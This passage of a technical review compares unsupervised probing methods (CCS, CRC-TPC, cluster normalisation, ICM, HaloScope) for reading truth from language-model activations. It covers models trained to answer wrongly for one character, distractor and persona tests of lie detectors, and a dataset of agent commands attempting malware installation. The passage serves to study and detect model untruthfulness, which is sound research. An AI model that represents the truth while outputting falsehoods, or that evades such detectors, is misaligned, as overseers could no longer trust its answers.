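| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 | |
| Difference of means | 76 | 69 | |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 | |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| CRC-TPC | 66 | 54 | 36 |

Every method recovered more than half the gap when fitted on Alice's prompts, so these models still represent the right answer while giving the wrong one. A labelled probe fitted on Bob's prompts did almost as well as one fitted on Alice's. Labelled probes beat the label-free ones throughout, even when both used contrast pairs.

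The last column is the most damaging for CCS. CCS is attractive mainly because it can train on questions nobody can answer, but adding those questions cut its recovery from 54% to 15%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 58%. Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to set the sign in this condition, so a badly chosen sign doesn't explain the drop. It probably happened because, on mixed data, "what this character would answer" satisfies the CCS loss as well as truth does, while on Alice's prompts alone the two are the same. The better results therefore depend on knowing which prompts to trust, which is a form of supervision.

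The label-free methods had one advantage in later layers, where labelled probes sometimes switched to predicting the model's output and so followed Bob's errors. CCS and CRC-TPC rarely did this. AUROC on Alice's easy questions predicted AUROC on Bob's well for these two methods but poorly for the labelled probes, so the choice of layer mattered more for the labelled probes. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where the probe's margin over 50% was at least 95% of its best margin. If the best layer reached 90%, for example, they would choose the first to reach 88%.

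Varied wording badly hurt the label-free methods. When the questions for Mistral 7B used a mixture of templates, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, and CRC-TPC's fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on the same pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52% and CRC-TPC to 64%. With this ending, CRC-TPC recovered 67% even when fitted on all the data, so failure on mixed data is not inevitable.

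Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without working out the right answers. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual a new prompt's outputs were in comparison. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 95%. Detection was worse on the three datasets where the model hardly behaved differently for Bob, which suggests that the method detected more than just his name.

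The design leaves out the important case where a model might use the same mechanism for every prompt, and that mechanism matches the truth wherever people can check but departs from it elsewhere, like the human simulator in the ELK problem. No set of prompts would then be safe to train on. The models also had to represent only two characters, far fewer than a model trained on ordinary text does.

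### Cluster normalisation step by step

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, remove the combination of answer word and final word that ordinary normalisation left in place in the Banana and Shed experiment:

1. Record the activations of both texts in every contrast pair.
2. Average the two activations in each pair.
3. Sort these averages into clusters. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need to know their number in advance.
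4. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from the "positive" texts and the average "negative" activation from the "negative" texts. Divide each half by its standard deviation.
5. Put the clusters back together and run CCS or CRC-TPC.

Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first is 3 if the text ends in "Banana" and −3 if it ends in "Shed". The second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The third is 2 for "positive … Banana" and "negative … Shed", and −2 for the other two combinations. Four reviews cover every case:

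| Final word | Right answer | "Positive" text | "Negative" text | Average of the pair | Difference, ordinary normalisation | Difference, cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | (3, 1, 2) | (3, −1, −2) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Banana | negative | (3, −1, 2) | (3, 1, −2) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, −2, 4) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Shed | positive | (−3, 1, −2) | (−3, −1, 2) | (−3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, −4) | (0, 2, 0) |
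| Shed | negative | (−3, −1, −2) | (−3, 1, 2) | (−3, 0, 0) | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −2, 0) |

Across all four reviews, the "positive" and "negative" texts both average (0, 0, 0), so ordinary normalisation changes nothing. The differences have a variance of 16 along the third axis and 4 along the truth axis, so CRC-TPC separates Banana from Shed.

The pair averages fall into two clusters, one for each final word. In the Banana cluster, the "positive" texts average (3, 0, 2) and the "negative" texts (3, 0, −2). Subtracting these averages removes the first and third numbers, leaving only the second, which represents truth. The same happens in the Shed cluster.

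The clustering uses pair averages because truth cancels in them. Every pair has one true text and one false one, so the clusters can't form around truth and the subtraction can't erase it by that route. (Laurito and colleagues note that this cancellation seems to hold in practice but needs more investigation.)

The method needs balanced answers within each cluster, just as it does across a whole dataset. If "positive" were right for every Banana review, subtracting the cluster's averages would remove truth as well. Such imbalance could easily arise outside an experiment. Suppose an expert's opinion appears in each prompt, the method clusters by that opinion, and the expert is right 90% of the time. In the simple model of class balance used earlier, truth would then keep only 36% of its variance. Laurito and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the opinions at random.

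### Gains on the distractor datasets

Laurito and colleagues repeated Farquhar and colleagues' distractor experiments on smaller models. The table gives average accuracy for Mistral-7B, using activations from three-quarters of the way through the network. The CommonClaim rows combine statements that invite misconceptions with the three prompt wordings from the original study.

| Data | CCS (%) | CCS with clusters | CRC-TPC (%) | CRC-TPC with clusters | Labelled probe |
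|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a random word | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal prompt | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

Clustering raised accuracy by 24 to 30 points on the random words. The test was fairly strict because Laurito and colleagues applied only ordinary normalisation to the test questions, so the probe had to work without clusters. Five other models gave broadly similar results. With Alice's opinion, the gains were smaller, and clustering made the probes worse for Phi-2.

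The original effect was also weaker on these models. On Mistral-7B, stating Alice's opinion left most CCS probes near chance, but few of them predicted her opinion. The experiment with Alice's implied opinion did not replicate. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters and may represent the implied opinion more clearly. The examples in the prompt reduced the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers about companies from 96% to 39%, but CRC-TPC still classified every company question correctly. This is good evidence that a direction found without labels can stay accurate when the model's output doesn't.

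### Simulated characters

Cluster normalisation made no difference to the CommonClaim results, where CRC-TPC was 13 points less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt had changed how the model represented the answer itself, leaving no separate distractor to remove. They also say that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

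Probes trained with labels can also fail on personas. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested existing probes on personas whose views contradict the facts. Most had an AUROC between 86% and 94% on one version of the data, but on a harder version many dropped sharply and some fell below chance. True statements in the harder version tended to be less probable as text and less consistent with the prompt's instructions. A probe trained on data that separated truth from both features did much better, so at least part of the failure came from the training data.

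*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a case where the probe failed although the activations still contained the right answer. In all the training examples, the true answer determined the answer the prompt prescribed, so neither training nor testing on more such data could reveal which of the two the probe had learned. Training on a mixture of contexts recovered the true answer perfectly in the main experiment, but this required labelled examples in which the two answers disagreed, which CCS and HaloScope don't have.

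### Political leaning, toxicity and sycophancy

The distractors so far were mostly artificial. Canavan and colleagues built more realistic tests in February 2026, in which the distracting feature was either common in real text or a known weakness of language models. Three datasets test whether a method finds truth or something more salient:

- GSM8K with added features has one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem. A randomly chosen solution either agrees with an answer that the prompt attributes to a professor, has extra punctuation, or uses a different tense.
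- LIAR has statements from a fact-checking website, with labels for both factual accuracy and political leaning. The two are uncorrelated.
- Civil Comments has comments from news sites, with labels for several kinds of incivility, such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

The methods fall into two families, and none uses labels for the task itself. The first family compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" after a question, with the question presented either alone or after examples with random labels. A bootstrapped version feeds the model's answers back in as examples for the next round. The second family consists of probes on contrast pairs, including CCS, CRC-TPC (called PCA in the study), probes with random weights, and a probe trained with labels on the much easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

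On GSM8K, the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation and within 2 with a changed tense. This fits the idea that a distractor reduces accuracy in proportion to its salience, but Canavan and colleagues inferred salience from the drop in accuracy and didn't measure it separately.

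The other two datasets show that the wording of the question may help little. When the prompt asked whether a LIAR statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still followed political leaning, and only ensembles of principal components did better. On Civil Comments, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the answers matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, for every method except bootstrapped prompting.

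Llama 3.1 8B, the model in these experiments, may not contain the facts needed to determine whether many of the LIAR statements are correct. That would explain low accuracy on the factual question, but not why the answers track political leaning instead. Someone without labels couldn't detect that they do.

Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on the maths problems with the professor's answer, but it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. The professor gives a different number for each problem, so the prompts may not form neat groups as those with "Alice thinks it is positive" and "Alice thinks it is negative" do. If so, the method helps mainly with distractors that take a few fixed values.

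### Imbalanced data and questions without an answer

The second challenge was class imbalance. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected, but about as well or better when trained only on incorrect ones.

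The second result is surprising, because subtracting the averages should then remove truth too. The language model may represent some solutions as more wrong than others. The simple model of class balance puts every false text at the same point. If the texts are spread out along the truth direction, some variation remains after the subtraction, and ranking them doesn't require the right cut-off. This doesn't explain why correct solutions behave differently.

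The results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a set of command sequences from an AI agent that was either doing a system administrator's task or trying to install malware. The methods did poorly on it even with balanced training data, partly because safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 75%. It reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B, and the imbalance couldn't affect it because it wasn't trained on the command sequences. With the 8B model it reached only 67%, while CCS with balanced data reached 75%.

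The third challenge was questions with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and value judgements in between. If $G$ is the set of maths scores and $P$ the set of political ones, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, their measure of relative confidence is

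$$\frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

Suppose the maths scores have a variance of 1. If the political scores have nearly the same average and a variance of 0.04, the measure is 96%. If their variance is also 1, the measure is 50%. If their average is also 4 units from the maths average, the measure drops to 10%, because the method is mainly separating maths from politics.

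Every method that used no labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 80%. CCS failed by separating the two sources of data. Bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct, according to a summary of the work by Canavan and colleagues. Mixing maths with politics is artificial, and CCS might do better on questions that look alike. The failure still matters for any test that relies on a probe giving middling scores to questions without a known answer, such as the one Burns proposed for identifying a model's own view.

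### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible repairs. One combines many label-free probes, in the hope that at least some track truth. The other uses labels for an easy task to steer the search on a hard one.

The ensembles sum the scores of up to 256 random probes or principal components. In the fully label-free version, each probe in turn gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but the ensemble then follows the majority, so it will still track a distractor if most probes do.

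The other version weights each probe by its AUROC on the number comparisons. The weights grow exponentially with AUROC, so a probe with 90% on this easy task counts about 20 times as much as one with 60%. This method finds candidate directions using the unlabelled data and uses the easy labels to select among them. A simpler approach trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus a supervised loss for the easy ones.

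On LIAR, only ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched accuracy better than political leaning. These ensembles did not avoid toxicity on Civil Comments. That makes sense for the version weighted by easy labels, since those labels come from number comparisons, which can show which direction tracks truth but not which kind of incivility a prompt refers to. Easy labels alone gave the best result on Ctrl-Z with the larger model but didn't fix the problem with political leaning on LIAR. Rescaling the probes in an ensemble to have equal variance, which should reduce the influence of salient features, lowered accuracy on the professor problems.

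No combination did well on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that someone who used such a method on questions without known answers might not find out that it had failed. Their tests left out methods that fine-tune the model.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) is the method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that beat CCS in an earlier comparison. It searches for labels using the model's outputs instead of its activations, and scores a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ by

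$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \text{ without example } i\big) - I(D),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to each label after seeing the other examples and their labels, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Two different answers to the same sum, for instance, can't both be true. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or changes one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so as not to get stuck.

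On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on the correct ones. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, ICM reached 68% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels and 53% for CCS.

ICM depends on salience as much as the probes do. The ICM paper shows this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no existing association between the sun and quality, and ICM did no better than guessing. A method without labels can find only concepts that already stand out for the model in the given task, so it can't learn an arbitrary preference.

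Later work makes the original results look less impressive. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that prompts containing examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between prompting with a bare question and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. Feeding the model's own answers back in and enforcing consistency closed 83% to 100% of it. They couldn't reproduce ICM from its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

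ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaks the correct labels. It forces two answers to the same question to get the same predicted label whenever their correct labels match. If the model recognises one answer as false, the rule therefore labels the other false answers correctly too. This makes the comparison with CCS on that dataset, where ICM leads by 28 points, unfair. ICM's 10-point lead on GSM8K doesn't have this problem, because the rule there compares only the numerical answers.

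### The missing test of HaloScope

Nobody seems to have planted a distractor in HaloScope's pool of answers or run it on quirky models. The closest work is *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which compares 22 hallucination detectors. Four of its six datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A program that only compared the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 98% on one of these datasets, so high scores there need not reflect anything about the model.

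In the other two datasets, the model answered freely. On HaluBench, labelled probes scored up to about 91%, but HaloScope and the other label-free detectors were near chance. On RAGTruth, every detector, including the labelled ones, scored between 43% and 57%, so that dataset provides little evidence about HaloScope in particular.

The HaluBench result would be serious if the benchmark had used the original method. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaloScope as scoring reconstruction error, which is the part of an activation that the top singular vectors leave out. The membership score measures the part that lies along those vectors. The five-answer example from earlier, where only E is hallucinated, shows how different these are with one vector:

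| Answer | Squared distance from the centre | Squared projection (membership score) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 32 | 32 | 0 |

E has the highest membership score but is tied for the lowest reconstruction error. A detector based on reconstruction error can therefore fail on data where HaloScope would succeed, and the benchmark result is weak evidence for or against the original method.

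Quirky models would allow a proper test of whether HaloScope detects wrong answers. In a pool where 80% of the prompts name Alice and 20% name Bob, most of the wrong answers come from Bob's prompts, so HaloScope could score well just by detecting the name. Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer by coincidence, so a researcher could check whether the membership score marks those answers as hallucinated too.

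Cluster normalisation would be hard to adapt to HaloScope. It is safe for CCS only because averaging each contrast pair cancels out truth, and HaloScope has no pairs. If the clustering algorithm put the hallucinated answers in their own cluster, subtracting that cluster's average would remove the distance that HaloScope relies on.
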